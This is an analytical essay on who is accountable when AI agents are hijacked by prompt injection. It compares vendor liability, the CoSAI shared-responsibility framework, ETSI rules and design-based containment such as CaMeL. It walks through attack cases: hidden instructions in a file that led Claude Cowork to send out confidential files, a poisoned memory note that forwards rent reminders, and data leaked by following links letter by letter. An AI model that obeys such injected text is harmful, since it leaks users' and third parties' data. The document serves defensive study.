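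In October, Google published the 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged the model's resistance to injection world class, but complained that for many scores in the report, "I had no way to tell what they meant". Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reported that, in Google's results from a Gray Swan benchmark, 0.7 per cent of attacks succeeded against Argon and none succeeded against the newer Carbon.

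These figures still do not let a builder rank the vendors. OpenAI's 8.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra is the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, but Help Net Security does not give the number of attempts behind Google's 0.7 per cent. VentureBeat found no industry standard for such tests and advised buyers to run their own, because vendors test with their own system prompts, not with the buyer's permissions and data.

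The duty would also have to cover each new version, because resistance can fall from one version to the next. It fell in Anthropic's coding tests and in OpenAI's connector score. In November 2026, OpenAI reported weaker resistance to jailbreaks in its GPT-6.2 models and adjusted them in response, as Mowshowitz recounts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A builder needs those results early enough to retest its product before the vendor withdraws the old version.

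Better disclosure would do little for the tenants in the email example. They did not choose the assistant and will never read a system card, and the builder may accept a known risk because the tenants would bear the loss. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that disclosure has to be backed by liability where much of the harm falls on outsiders.

### Objections to making the vendor liable

A vendor cannot know what each customer has connected to its model. Darapaneni and colleagues offer a rough formula for the harm an agent can do:

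expected harm = P(failure) × exposure × action authority × propagation

The risk from prompt injection depends on four factors: how susceptible the model is to injected instructions, the value at risk, what the agent may change without a human, and how many further steps follow before somebody notices the failure. This is a way of thinking about the risk, not a measured law. Vendor training mainly lowers the model's susceptibility. A property-management firm that uses an assistant could reduce the value at risk by limiting the assistant to one shared folder. The assistant's builder could remove the send function so that the assistant can do less without a human, and add an alert on unusual searches so that somebody notices a failure sooner. A vendor's duty therefore makes most sense if it covers the model's resistance to injection and the accuracy of what the vendor publishes about that resistance.

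Strict liability, under which a vendor pays for harm even if it took all reasonable care, could also raise prices or restrict access. In the example with 1,000 builders and no approval step, £5 million of harm remains after the vendor trains its model. To cover it, the vendor would have to charge each customer an average of £5,000 more. If it cannot tell an email summariser from a payments agent, it will charge both the same, and the cautious builder will subsidise the risky one. It might also turn away small customers. In Tsoy's model, strict minimum safety levels increase investment but reduce profits, and can slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

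A milder rule would make the vendor pay only if it had trained or tested its model less carefully than a competent vendor would. This would limit the effect on prices, but a court would need a standard of competent practice. Comparable published tests could help supply one.

Tsoy's results give some support to the worry that making the vendor responsible would make builders careless. When the provider does more safety training, each firm cuts its own by the same effective amount until it does none, although the total never falls. That is reassuring only where one party's effort can replace the other's, and training cannot replace permission limits. If a builder drops its approval step because the model scores well, the rare injection that succeeds can do its full damage.

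*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that developers should be less liable, and deployers or users more liable, when someone downstream removes safeguards. When nobody can prove who contributed what, it points to the US law on cleaning up polluted sites, under which each contributor is liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. Under that rule, the tenants in the email example would not have to prove a fault inside a model they cannot inspect, and the vendor and the builder would have a reason to keep records.

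### Vendors that sell their own assistants

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also application builders when they build assistants on their own models. They cannot say they don't know how these assistants are deployed, because they chose the tools, the default permissions and the approval steps.

Anthropic fills both roles in Claude Cowork, its assistant for working with files on a user's computer. Days after Cowork launched, the security company PromptArmor hid an injection in a file that looked like a harmless set of instructions for the assistant. VentureBeat reports that the hidden text made Claude send confidential files out through Anthropic's own web address, which Cowork's sandbox allowed. Anthropic controlled both the model and the sandbox. A more resistant model might have ignored the text, and a tighter sandbox might have blocked the transfer. Willison objected that it was unfair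 to expect ordinary users to watch for signs of an injection.

The double role can also leave customers with weaker protection than the vendor's own products. When professional attackers made 10 attempts in each of 129 browser environments, 31.5 per cent of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. According to VentureBeat, the lower figure applies to Anthropic's Claude in Chrome and Cowork, while customers who call the model through the API do not get those safeguards. A small company building a browser assistant on Opus 4.8 would have to build its own safeguards while competing with its supplier. If vendors have the main duty to defend against these attacks, they should offer such safeguards to their customers too, or at least tell customers which figure applies to them.

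Google's *mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes the defences Google adds around its model in Workspace and the Gemini app. Google can retrain the model and still adds these defences, so builders who cannot retrain it have even more reason to add their own.

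## The view that each layer has its own responsible party

A third view is that when one company trains the model and others host it or build on it, each is responsible for the part it controls. The most detailed version is a framework that the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, published in May 2026. CoSAI adapted it from the way cloud companies already divide responsibility with their customers.

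### Shared responsibility in cloud computing

A company that runs its own computers has to secure everything from the building to the data. If it rents from a cloud provider, some of that work moves to the provider. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, a training page, explains how the split depends on what the customer rents:

- Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) means renting machines. The provider secures the data centre, the network hardware and the host machines, while the customer secures the operating system and everything it runs there.
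- Platform as a service (PaaS) adds a managed environment for running software. The provider looks after the operating system, and the customer secures its own code, settings and access controls.
- Software as a service (SaaS) is a finished application, such as web-based email. The provider runs all of it, and the customer decides who can log in and how to configure it.

In all three cases, customers remain responsible for their data, accounts, devices and settings. If a customer leaves a storage folder open to the public, the leak is the customer's fault, even though the provider owns the disk.

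Dividing responsibility by layer works well in cloud computing because the boundaries are technical. A PaaS customer cannot patch the operating system, and after a breach an investigator can usually tell a missed patch from a badly configured folder. Responsibility for a prompt injection is harder to assign, because the same hostile sentence passes through the connector, the harness, the platform and the model, and any of their owners might have stopped it.

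### Microsoft's version for AI

Microsoft extends the scheme to AI with three layers. The platform layer contains the model and the infrastructure that runs it. The application layer contains the product, including its plugins and data connections, and the usage layer covers how people use the product. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security. A company that buys Copilot therefore leaves most of the security work to Microsoft, while one that builds a product on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service must secure the product itself.

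Microsoft wants safety systems at both the platform and application layers. The platform's system filters harmful inputs and outputs, while the application's inspects the material going into the prompt and the product's exchanges with plugins and connectors, which is where an indirect injection would arrive. Microsoft also advises organisations to start with finished products like Copilot, because these leave customers the least to secure. That is sensible for a firm with no security staff, though it also favours Microsoft's own products.

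The training page is less helpful on prompt injection because it doesn't distinguish customers who build a product from those who buy one. Microsoft lists prompt injection among the risks that customers need to address through input validation, access controls and monitoring. A Copilot customer can restrict which files the assistant reads, but Microsoft's software assembles the prompt, so the customer has little opportunity to validate its contents.

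### CoSAI's five layers and eight roles

Governments have also noticed that responsibility for AI agents is unclear. In May 2026, the US cyber security agency CISA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK listed "accountability gaps" among the risks of agents (CISA, 2026). Their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), has a section on accountability risks.

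CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026) describes how, after an incident, the model provider usually blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the application team blames the model. To prevent this, CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) breaks a system into components and requires "exactly one accountable party" for each. That party answers for the outcome, although others may do some of the work.

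CoSAI sorts the components into five layers and the people and companies into eight roles.

| Layer | What it covers | Main roles |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Regulation, company policy and how staff use the system | AI system governance; AI system users |
| Information | The sensitivity of data, and which data an agent may retrieve or keep | Data provider |
| Application | The product, its tools and its guardrails | Application developer; agentic platform and framework provider |
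| Platform | Hosting, running the model and controlling access | AI platform provider; AI model serving |
| Model provider | Training, testing and documenting the model | Model provider |

Unlike Microsoft, CoSAI separates the model from the platform, which suits models that run on another company's cloud. Its "agentic platform and framework provider" supplies software for planning, memory and running tools, so a company that sells a ready-made harness has this role.

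In the email example, the property-management firm fills both roles in the top layer, and the small software company is the application developer. The supplier of the mail connector has no obvious role. CoSAI makes the application developer accountable for plugins and data connections, so the software company would be responsible for a connector it bought from someone else. This at least gives the company a reason to choose the connector carefully.

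### A chatbot that exposes personal data

CoSAI applies the framework to a customer-service chatbot connected to a database. A prompt injection gets past the guardrails, and the chatbot reveals personal data. Four parties are accountable for different things:

- The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility to injection, and for documenting known weaknesses in the model card, a document published with the model.
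- The platform provider answers for protections in the infrastructure, such as keeping different customers' processes apart so that damage cannot spread.
- The application developer answers for guardrails, input validation and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from personal data.
- The deploying organisation answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could access and having a plan for incidents.

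Investigators can then ask which controls failed and who has to repair each one. If the chatbot queried the database through an account that could read every customer's record, the developer would have to replace that account with one limited to the logged-in customer. That restriction would have prevented the leak even if the model had followed the attacker's instructions. Isolating the platform's customers from one another would have made no difference, because the attacker never left the one company's system.

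CoSAI asks more of vendors than AWS does, since AWS leaves prevention to the customer. But CoSAI sets no limit on how susceptible a model may be. A vendor that reports that its model follows one hostile message in a hundred has met its duty to document the weakness, but CoSAI doesn't specify whether that rate is low enough to meet the vendor's duty over the weakness itself.

The duties of the developer and the deploying organisation also overlap. The developer controls access to the data, and the organisation decides what access to allow. If the organisation never made that decision and the developer connected the whole database, both failed. Under the framework, each would have something to fix, but the framework would not determine how to divide the cost of the leak between them.

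### Who answers for each part of a prompt

CoSAI also divides up the text that reaches the model. This table combines CoSAI's rows for planning, tool calls and multi-step work because their entries are identical.

| Part of the prompt | Infrastructure (IaaS) | Platform (PaaS) | Finished software (SaaS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| System prompt | Customer | Customer | Application developer |
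| Retrieved documents | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
| Planning, tool calls and multi-step work | Customer | Agentic provider | Application developer |
| Built-in safety prompts | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

"Customer" refers to different companies in different columns. In the email example, the software company is the customer when it rents a model from the hosting platform. When it sells the finished assistant to the property-management firm, the firm is the customer and the software company is the application developer. The contractor's hostile quotation is a retrieved document, so the software company is responsible for it under the SaaS column. Under the PaaS column, responsibility for the same email is shared, presumably between the software company and the platform.

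The row for user input makes sense if the user is an employee. The user of a public chatbot, though, may be the attacker, and the organisation that bought the chatbot would then be responsible for the attacker's message. That organisation chose to put the chatbot on a public website, but it probably cannot inspect or change the software that processes the message.

### How accountability shifts as agents become more autonomous

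CoSAI grades agents from level 0 to level 5 on a scale adapted from the one used for self-driving vehicles. As an agent needs less human involvement, accountability for its behaviour moves away from the user.

| Level | What the human does | CoSAI's example | Who is accountable for the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Carries out the whole task, using information from the system | Search | User or organisation |
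| 1 | Starts each action | Code completion | User or organisation |
| 2 | Reviews and approves plans | Drafting documents | Application developer |
| 3 | Monitors while the agent works within set limits | Automated testing | Application developer |
| 4 | Handles exceptions | Scheduled reports | Application developer and agentic provider |
| 5 | Reviews the work afterwards | Research agents | Application developer and agentic provider |

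At levels 4 and 5, the deploying organisation is still responsible for setting the agent's limits and deciding when a human should step in. CoSAI also asks for more evidence at higher levels. It says organisations should test human override every quarter at levels 2 and 3, and the shutdown switch every month or after each deployment at levels 4 and 5. For level 5 agents, it advises deploying organisations to demand contract clauses that make the agentic provider accountable for the results of decisions spanning several domains.

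It is reasonable to hold people responsible for actions they start themselves, but prompt injection can make an assistant take actions its user did not start. The lettings manager asked only for a summary, and the hostile email caused the search and the forwarding. An assistant designed for level 1 could therefore behave like a level 4 agent during an attack, unless the harness stops it from taking further steps. If accountability were based on the intended level, the manager's firm would be responsible for actions the manager never requested.

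Approval at level 2 can also provide little protection. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may click through approval requests without reading them, which creates only "the illusion of oversight". CoSAI's scale addresses this fairly well by making the application developer accountable for the approval process. If the approval box showed an unfamiliar address without explaining where it came from, the developer could not simply blame the manager for clicking "yes".

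The scale also casts doubt on Anthropic's refusal to fix the calendar attack on Claude Desktop Extensions. CoSAI places an agent that no longer needs approval at level 3 or above, where it holds the application developer, in this case Anthropic, accountable.

### Other ways of dividing the roles

The Frontier Model Forum lists developers, deployers, suppliers of tools and harnesses, users, and third parties such as shops whose websites agents visit. Its brief recommends that security guidance for each group cover the layers that group directly controls, but does not require one accountable party. It says model developers still have work to do against prompt injection. Deployers can isolate agents, restrict their access and monitor them, while users choose which permissions to grant.

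The brief defines the suppliers of tools and harnesses but gives them no duties. This is strange, since the Frontier Model Forum describes the harness as a natural place to monitor and control an agent's actions. Much of the brief also describes what each group "can" do, so a company could ignore the advice without clearly breaching it.

ETSI, a European standards organisation, uses firmer language. Its standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) succeeded TS 104 223, a technical specification from April 2025. According to Wired-Gov, the new standard builds on a UK government code of practice. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reported that the National Cyber Security Centre's advice on reducing prompt injection risk aligned with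 the earlier specification.

ETSI gives most duties to three groups. Developers create or adapt models and systems, system operators deploy and maintain them, and data custodians control the data's permissions and integrity. End-users have few duties and mostly receive information and protection. Another category, "affected entities", covers people who may never use the system, such as the tenants in the email example. One company can hold several of these roles.

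ETSI's definition of a developer covers both the company that trains a model and the company that builds a product on it, so the standard does little to settle a dispute between the two. It also requires both developers and system operators to ensure that systems withstand adversarial attacks, and to limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to what it needs. No model is yet guaranteed to resist prompt injection, so the permissions rule is much easier to comply with and to check.

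The standard is more useful on what companies have to tell each other. If developers find a threat they cannot resolve, ETSI requires them to tell system operators, who must tell end-users. The software company would have to warn the property-management firm that a stranger's email might sometimes take control of the assistant, and the firm would have to warn its lettings manager. ETSI recommends but does not require that developers share test results and offer previews of new model versions, although builders need both to retest their products.

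The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) divides duties but makes one party responsible for the whole agent. The Alliance, a non-profit, had already assigned 247 control objectives among five supply-chain roles. For agents, it added an "Agent Owner" with "ultimate, non-delegable accountability" for everything the agent does, including work it hands to other agents. CoSAI has no equivalent role, although its governance role includes planning for incidents and assigning accountability across the layers.

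### Where CoSAI's tables say "shared"

CoSAI's main table lists the customer's and provider's responsibilities for five layers under four types of service. Eleven of the customer's 20 entries are "Shared", and seven are "Customer-owned", which CoSAI defines as full accountability with no default controls from the provider. Yet all 20 of the provider's entries are "Provider-managed", including the seven where CoSAI holds the customer fully accountable.

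The shared entries are defensible because two companies can share a layer while each component in it still has one accountable party. For example, the application layer might include an approval step that the platform supplies and the builder configures. CoSAI defines "Shared" to mean that the parties have complementary duties.

That defence does not cover the more detailed assignments. Retrieved documents, the usual route for indirect prompt injection, are a single item in the prompt table, but they are marked "Shared" under PaaS, CoSAI's category for Bedrock and similar hosting platforms. At levels 4 and 5, CoSAI gives the application developer and agentic provider "shared accountability" for an agent's behaviour. Its list of evidence also names two accountable parties for each of the information, application and platform layers.

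Responsibility for controlling tools is also unclear. CoSAI gives the agentic provider "primary responsibility" for safety controls on running tools and the application developer a supporting role, but elsewhere it makes the application developer accountable for application safety systems. If a purchased harness lets an assistant send mail without approval, the harness supplier and the application developer could each cite a passage in their favour. They would have to write their own agreement to resolve this, for example by requiring the supplier to provide a working approval step and the developer to switch it on.

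### Attacks that cross several layers

A chained attack can succeed even if each component works as its owner intended. Suppose the hostile quotation makes the email assistant store a false note saying that the firm's accountant needs copies of all rent reminders, and giving the attacker's address. A week later, the manager asks the assistant to send the reminders, and it copies them to the attacker.

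The connector correctly returned the original email, the memory system correctly stored and retrieved the note, and the mail server sent messages from an authorised account. The model was susceptible to the injection, but its vendor had published that weakness. The mistake was to let a stranger's text become a trusted note that could influence outgoing mail, and this depended on how several components worked together.

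CoSAI addresses parts of this problem. It tells application developers to limit an agent's memory to the data needed for the task, and says that information passed between agents should be subject to the same controls as data from users. An agentic provider has to supply those controls, and the application developer has to configure them. In this example, the software company would probably have the most to fix, because it connected memory to the send function.

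Still, someone has to test the whole system, since separate tests can be misleading. Suppose the platform's classifier misses 10 per cent of hostile emails, and the model, tested separately, follows the instructions in 10 per cent of hostile emails. If these failures are independent, 1 per cent of the emails get past both defences, but if the same emails fool both, 10 per cent do. The platform and the vendor could each report accurate results without knowing which figure applies to the customer's product.

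ETSI requires system operators to test a system before deployment, with support from developers, which at least makes one group responsible for testing the parts together. CoSAI proposes a committee within the deploying organisation with a lead for each of the five layers, along with exercises to test how vendors would coordinate during an incident. A bank could probably do this, but a property-management firm with a few dozen staff would struggle to fill the committee and might never see the prompts it was supposed to investigate.

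### The companies behind the framework

Employees of companies with an interest in where responsibility falls helped write and review CoSAI's framework. Contributors included staff from Cisco, Intel and Meta, and reviewers included staff from Google, Amazon and Anthropic. Employees of Anthropic and IBM chaired the technical steering committee. None of the named affiliations is a consumer group. CoSAI states that the document does not necessarily represent the views of all its members, so the involvement of Anthropic's staff does not commit Anthropic to follow it.

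These companies know how the systems work, and the framework does not consistently favour them. Model providers are accountable under it for susceptibility to injection and are expected to publish vulnerability disclosures. Anthropic and Google did not meet the second expectation when they paid Aonan Guan for attacks on their coding agents without publishing advisories. But the framework sets no minimum level of resistance and no penalty, which is convenient for vendors.

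### What the framework leaves to contracts and law

CoSAI states that it does not define consequences for failure. It leaves enforcement, liability and remedies to regulation, contracts and company policy, and advises organisations to cover them in their contracts with each vendor. On this account, the framework is meant to divide the work and specify the evidence each party should produce, so that a court or a contract can determine who pays.

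That is a fair defence, because even under a strict liability rule, somebody has to establish what each company was supposed to do. CoSAI asks model providers for model cards and the results of simulated attacks, among other documents. It asks platform providers for a summary of security testing, commitments on incident response and a SOC 2 report, which is an independent auditor's assessment of a company's controls. Agentic providers should document how their agents behave and how a human can override them. The software company could use these documents to compare suppliers before an attack and as evidence after one.

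*The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (2026), an opinion piece in Security Boulevard, argues that defining responsibility is "necessary but not sufficient" without independent evidence that each party has done its job. It proposes audits modelled on SOC 2. These would be useful for checking whether a platform keeps logs or a builder restricts permissions. They would be less useful for the model itself, because an auditor would need a test that reflected the customer's product and a standard for an acceptable result.

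Contracts will also protect some customers better than others. A large bank may be able to insist on test results, quick notice of weaknesses and compensation, while a small software company may have to accept a vendor's standard terms. CoSAI's plan allows a month to set up governance and add tables of responsibilities to vendor contracts, which seems optimistic for any customer with little bargaining power.

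Even with good contracts, a rare injection in the email example might get through and expose some tenants' bank details. This could happen even if the vendor published accurate test results, the software company added an approval step, and the firm restricted access to its mailboxes. ETSI acknowledges that risk remains after all these controls, but neither ETSI nor CoSAI says who should compensate the tenants when every party has done what it was asked to do.

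## The view that the flaw will persist and must be contained by design

A fourth view is that if no party can stop every attack, the people who design and run a system should assume that an attacker will occasionally control its model, and should limit in advance what the model could then do. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre takes this position. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", adapting the older computer security idea of a "confused deputy".

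### The original confused deputy

The idea comes from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy recounts how customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write files in the compiler's home directory so that it could record statistics about its own use. The company also kept its billing records there. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

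Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not indicate which it was using when it opened a file. Tymshare first added a command for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and grant permission to use it. The compiler would hold a token for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer with no token for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

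The email assistant has a similar problem, because it reads a stranger's words and has the lettings manager's authority. But Tymshare's programmers knew which file served which purpose and could write that distinction into the code. A language model cannot reliably make that distinction, so David C calls it inherently confusable.

David C therefore puts more weight on deterministic safeguards that restrict a system's actions than on keeping hostile text away from the model. Buyers should distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. If the remaining risk is intolerable, as it might be for an assistant that releases tenants' deposits on emailed instructions, ordinary software would be the better choice.

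### Who decides what the model can reach

On this view, the main duty falls on whoever decides what the model can read and do. In the email example, the software company supplied the send function and the property-management firm opened every mailbox to the model. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) similarly argues that the architects of an agent system, not the trainers of the model, should decide how far to trust each piece of data.

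AWS also gives builders the main responsibility, but asks them to prevent attacks. Builders can meet a duty to restrict access, and auditors can check that they have, as they can with ETSI's rule on permissions.

Sometimes a user makes the decision. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists data-stealing attacks on more than a dozen products and notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which the data left. Vendors cannot do this for people who combine tools themselves. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, encourages such combinations. A manager who adds a web-browsing tool to an email assistant has made a security decision, probably without realising it. Giving that manager the main duty to defend against attacks would be harsh, but the firm could control which tools its staff may add.

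### Limiting access, actions and outgoing data

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends least privilege, which means giving an agent no more access than its user has, and less where possible. It applies the same principle to tools. An agent that searches for files should have a tool that only searches, rather than the standard `find` command, which can also run programs on the files it finds.

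**Dropping privileges.** David C describes a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's level. The contractor who sent the quotation cannot search the firm's mailboxes, so the assistant could not search them either once the quotation was in its prompt. The harness could enforce this by withdrawing the search and send functions whenever it adds outside mail to the prompt. The assistant could still summarise the quotation, but it could not compare the prices with last year's invoices in the same session. The rule also relies on knowing who wrote the text, so an assistant processing a message from a colleague's hacked account would keep the colleague's privileges.

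A sandbox is a restricted environment with limited access to files and networks. Willison endorses Johann Rehberger's advice to run unattended coding agents in a sandbox and keep home folders, access keys and cloud credentials out of it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an agent that writes and runs code to answer questions using a company database. A sandbox stops that code from damaging systems outside it, but private records can still leak through the agent's answers and charts.

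One design defence is to limit outgoing traffic, because an attacker who controls a model with access to private data still needs a way to receive the data. Anthropic restricted Claude's web-reading tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, which blocked the usual trick of adding private data to the end of the attacker's web address. At first the tool could also follow links on pages it had fetched, which led to a leak that Anthropic fixed in 2026. The researcher Ayush Paul had built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following one link after another. Every address complied with the rule, but the rule did not cover the sequence of visits, which revealed the name.

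**Checks by the receiving system.** The mail server or bank that receives an agent's request can apply its own limits. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential can let an agent into a system without establishing what the agent is allowed to do there. It tells security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for and whether its task is permitted. If the email assistant sends mail through the manager's account, the server cannot tell which of them sent a message. The firm could give the assistant its own account and have the server refuse any message from it to a new address, which would work even if the harness failed.

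These controls can also fail. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, described attacks in which lists of approved commands helped the attacker, because the agent already had permission to run everything the attack needed. In other attacks, the agent's output changed the boundaries of its sandbox. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports that Fogel wants live monitoring and short-lived credentials in addition to such limits.

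### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test of whether an injection could steal data. An agent is at risk if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Communication includes loading an image or showing a link for the user to click. The email assistant has all three. Removing any one of them blocks the theft, and Willison thinks outside communication is generally the easiest to remove.

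Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third property to include any change of state, such as making a payment. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of the properties in a session. An agent that needs all three should have human supervision or another reliable check. Meta offers three designs for an email bot:

- The bot reads private mail and sends messages freely, but processes new mail only from trusted senders.
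- It reads mail from anyone and sends messages freely, but has no access to sensitive data or systems.
- It reads private mail and mail from strangers, but sends messages only to trusted recipients or after a human has checked the draft.

Only the last would be much use to the property-management firm, which has to deal with strangers and look up its own records. Meta also lets an agent change its permissions during a session. For instance, it could browse the web, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

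In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objected to the second design because an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do harm even without private data. For example, a hostile enquiry could make an agent that manages the firm's public listings delete them all. Fogel objected more broadly in 2026 that research had already shown attacks working with only two of the properties present, though Infosecurity Magazine does not identify the research. Fogel still considers both rules helpful for reducing damage.

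The objection is stronger against Meta's rule than against Willison's. Willison's trifecta concerns stolen data, so deleting a listing falls outside it. Meta's rule covers changes of state but still permits an unsupervised agent to make them after reading a stranger's text. Meta says the rule addresses only the most serious consequences and that misinformation can still get through. For example, even with the send function removed, the pale text in the contractor's quotation could make the summary give false bank details, and the manager might pay the attacker.

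### Six design patterns and what they give up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They propose six ways to build agents that follow it.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Requests that the builder did not anticipate | Cause a listed action through a malicious request |
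| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Changing the plan in response to what it reads | Alter the content of a planned action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools examines each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that do not divide neatly by document | Make the model misjudge the attacker's own document |
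| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads untrusted text | Following legitimate instructions in that text | Corrupt the information that the second model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program for the whole task, and software then runs it on untrusted data | Tasks that the model cannot plan in advance | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
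| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request from the prompt after acting on it | Answers that fit the user's wording | Influence the action taken before the removal |

How much usefulness is lost depends on the product. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant would lose little by fixing its plan in advance, since a stranger's message should rarely determine what it does next. It could still leak data through a planned reply, for instance in invisible characters. A coding agent would lose more. In their safest design, it receives only a formal description of outside code, with method names of perhaps 30 characters or fewer, without the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

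Red Hat reports that agents sometimes fail at their tasks when untrusted text is converted into a few approved types of data, because the conversion removes context. Red Hat adds that each application needs its own version of this defence, which makes it hard for a platform to supply and leaves the work with the builder.

### How CaMeL handles an email

The best-known system of the code-then-execute type is CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning". Debenedetti and colleagues, from Google and ETH Zurich, introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL closes a gap in the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023.

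Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the gap with a request to send a document to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. The planning model never reads the notes, so a hostile line in them cannot make it call an extra tool. But the second model has to read the notes to find Bob's address, and the hostile line can make it return the attacker's address instead. The system then follows the original plan but sends the document to the attacker.

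Suppose the lettings manager asks the email assistant to summarise the unread mail and forward the contractor's quotation to the landlord, whose address is somewhere in those messages. With CaMeL, the planning model sees this request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the mail. It writes a program in a restricted form of the Python language, roughly like this:

```
mail = get_unread_mail()
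summary = reader("Summarise these messages", mail)
show_user(summary)
quote = reader("Find the contractor's quotation", mail)
address = reader("Find the landlord's address", mail)
send_email(to=address, body=quote)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then carries out the program:

1. It fetches the mail and attaches labels recording where the mail came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, although they describe data and are not permission tokens like Hardy's.
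2. It passes the mail to the reader, a second model with no tools. The pale text in the quotation may corrupt the reader's answers. It cannot start a search for tenants' bank details, because the program contains no such search.
3. It copies the labels to everything derived from the mail, so `summary`, `quote` and `address` all count as untrusted.
4. Before sending anything, it runs a policy, a short function that examines the requested action, its inputs and their labels. The firm's policy might allow a recipient only if the manager typed the address or it appears in the firm's address book. Otherwise the interpreter refuses or asks the manager.

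The policy blocks the message if the hostile text has replaced the landlord's address with the attacker's. It also blocks the message if the address is genuine but the landlord is new to the firm. Much of the usefulness lost with CaMeL comes from blocking legitimate requests like this one.

A builder can put CaMeL around a hosted model without the vendor's help, because neither model needs retraining. The planning model's vendor never sees the mail, and the model that reads it can be a smaller one on the firm's own computers. But someone has to write and update the policies, which Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge is a burden. The software company would have to build the interpreter, while only the firm knows which recipients to trust.

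### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents simulated tasks and plants injections in the data they read. They said CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with and without its policies, and compared it with their own system, Randori. The last column counts only attack runs that finished.

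| System | Model | Tasks completed when not under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

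Turning on the policies cut the share of tasks CaMeL completed by nearly half, from about 70 per cent to 37.5 per cent. The test had only 16 different tasks, so the margin of error on the lower figure is about 27 percentage points either way. But another system, TypeGuard, showed a similar drop on AgentDojo's tasks for the messaging service Slack, from 15 of 21 tasks to 8, when its developers turned on similar policies. CaMeL with policies completed 7 of those 21 tasks.

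The policies seem to add little security relative to the tasks lost, since only five of 622 attacks succeeded without them. One reason so few succeeded is that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the user's task would never involve, so a fixed plan was generally enough to stop the attack. Real attackers could concentrate on the remaining third, such as payment requests where only the recipient needs to change. A deployed system could also recover some of the lost tasks by asking the user, though this would mean more approval requests.

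### What CaMeL does not prevent

CaMeL does not stop an attacker from corrupting information within an approved plan. The summary of the quotation may be false, and the manager will not be able to tell from the labels.

CaMeL also cannot protect a user who asks an agent to obey a document. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it specifies. If an attacker has replaced the file, the payment goes to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues do not count this among the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop. In another task, the user asks the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. With policies off, the planning model sometimes wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file, which restored the weakness that separating the two models should have removed.

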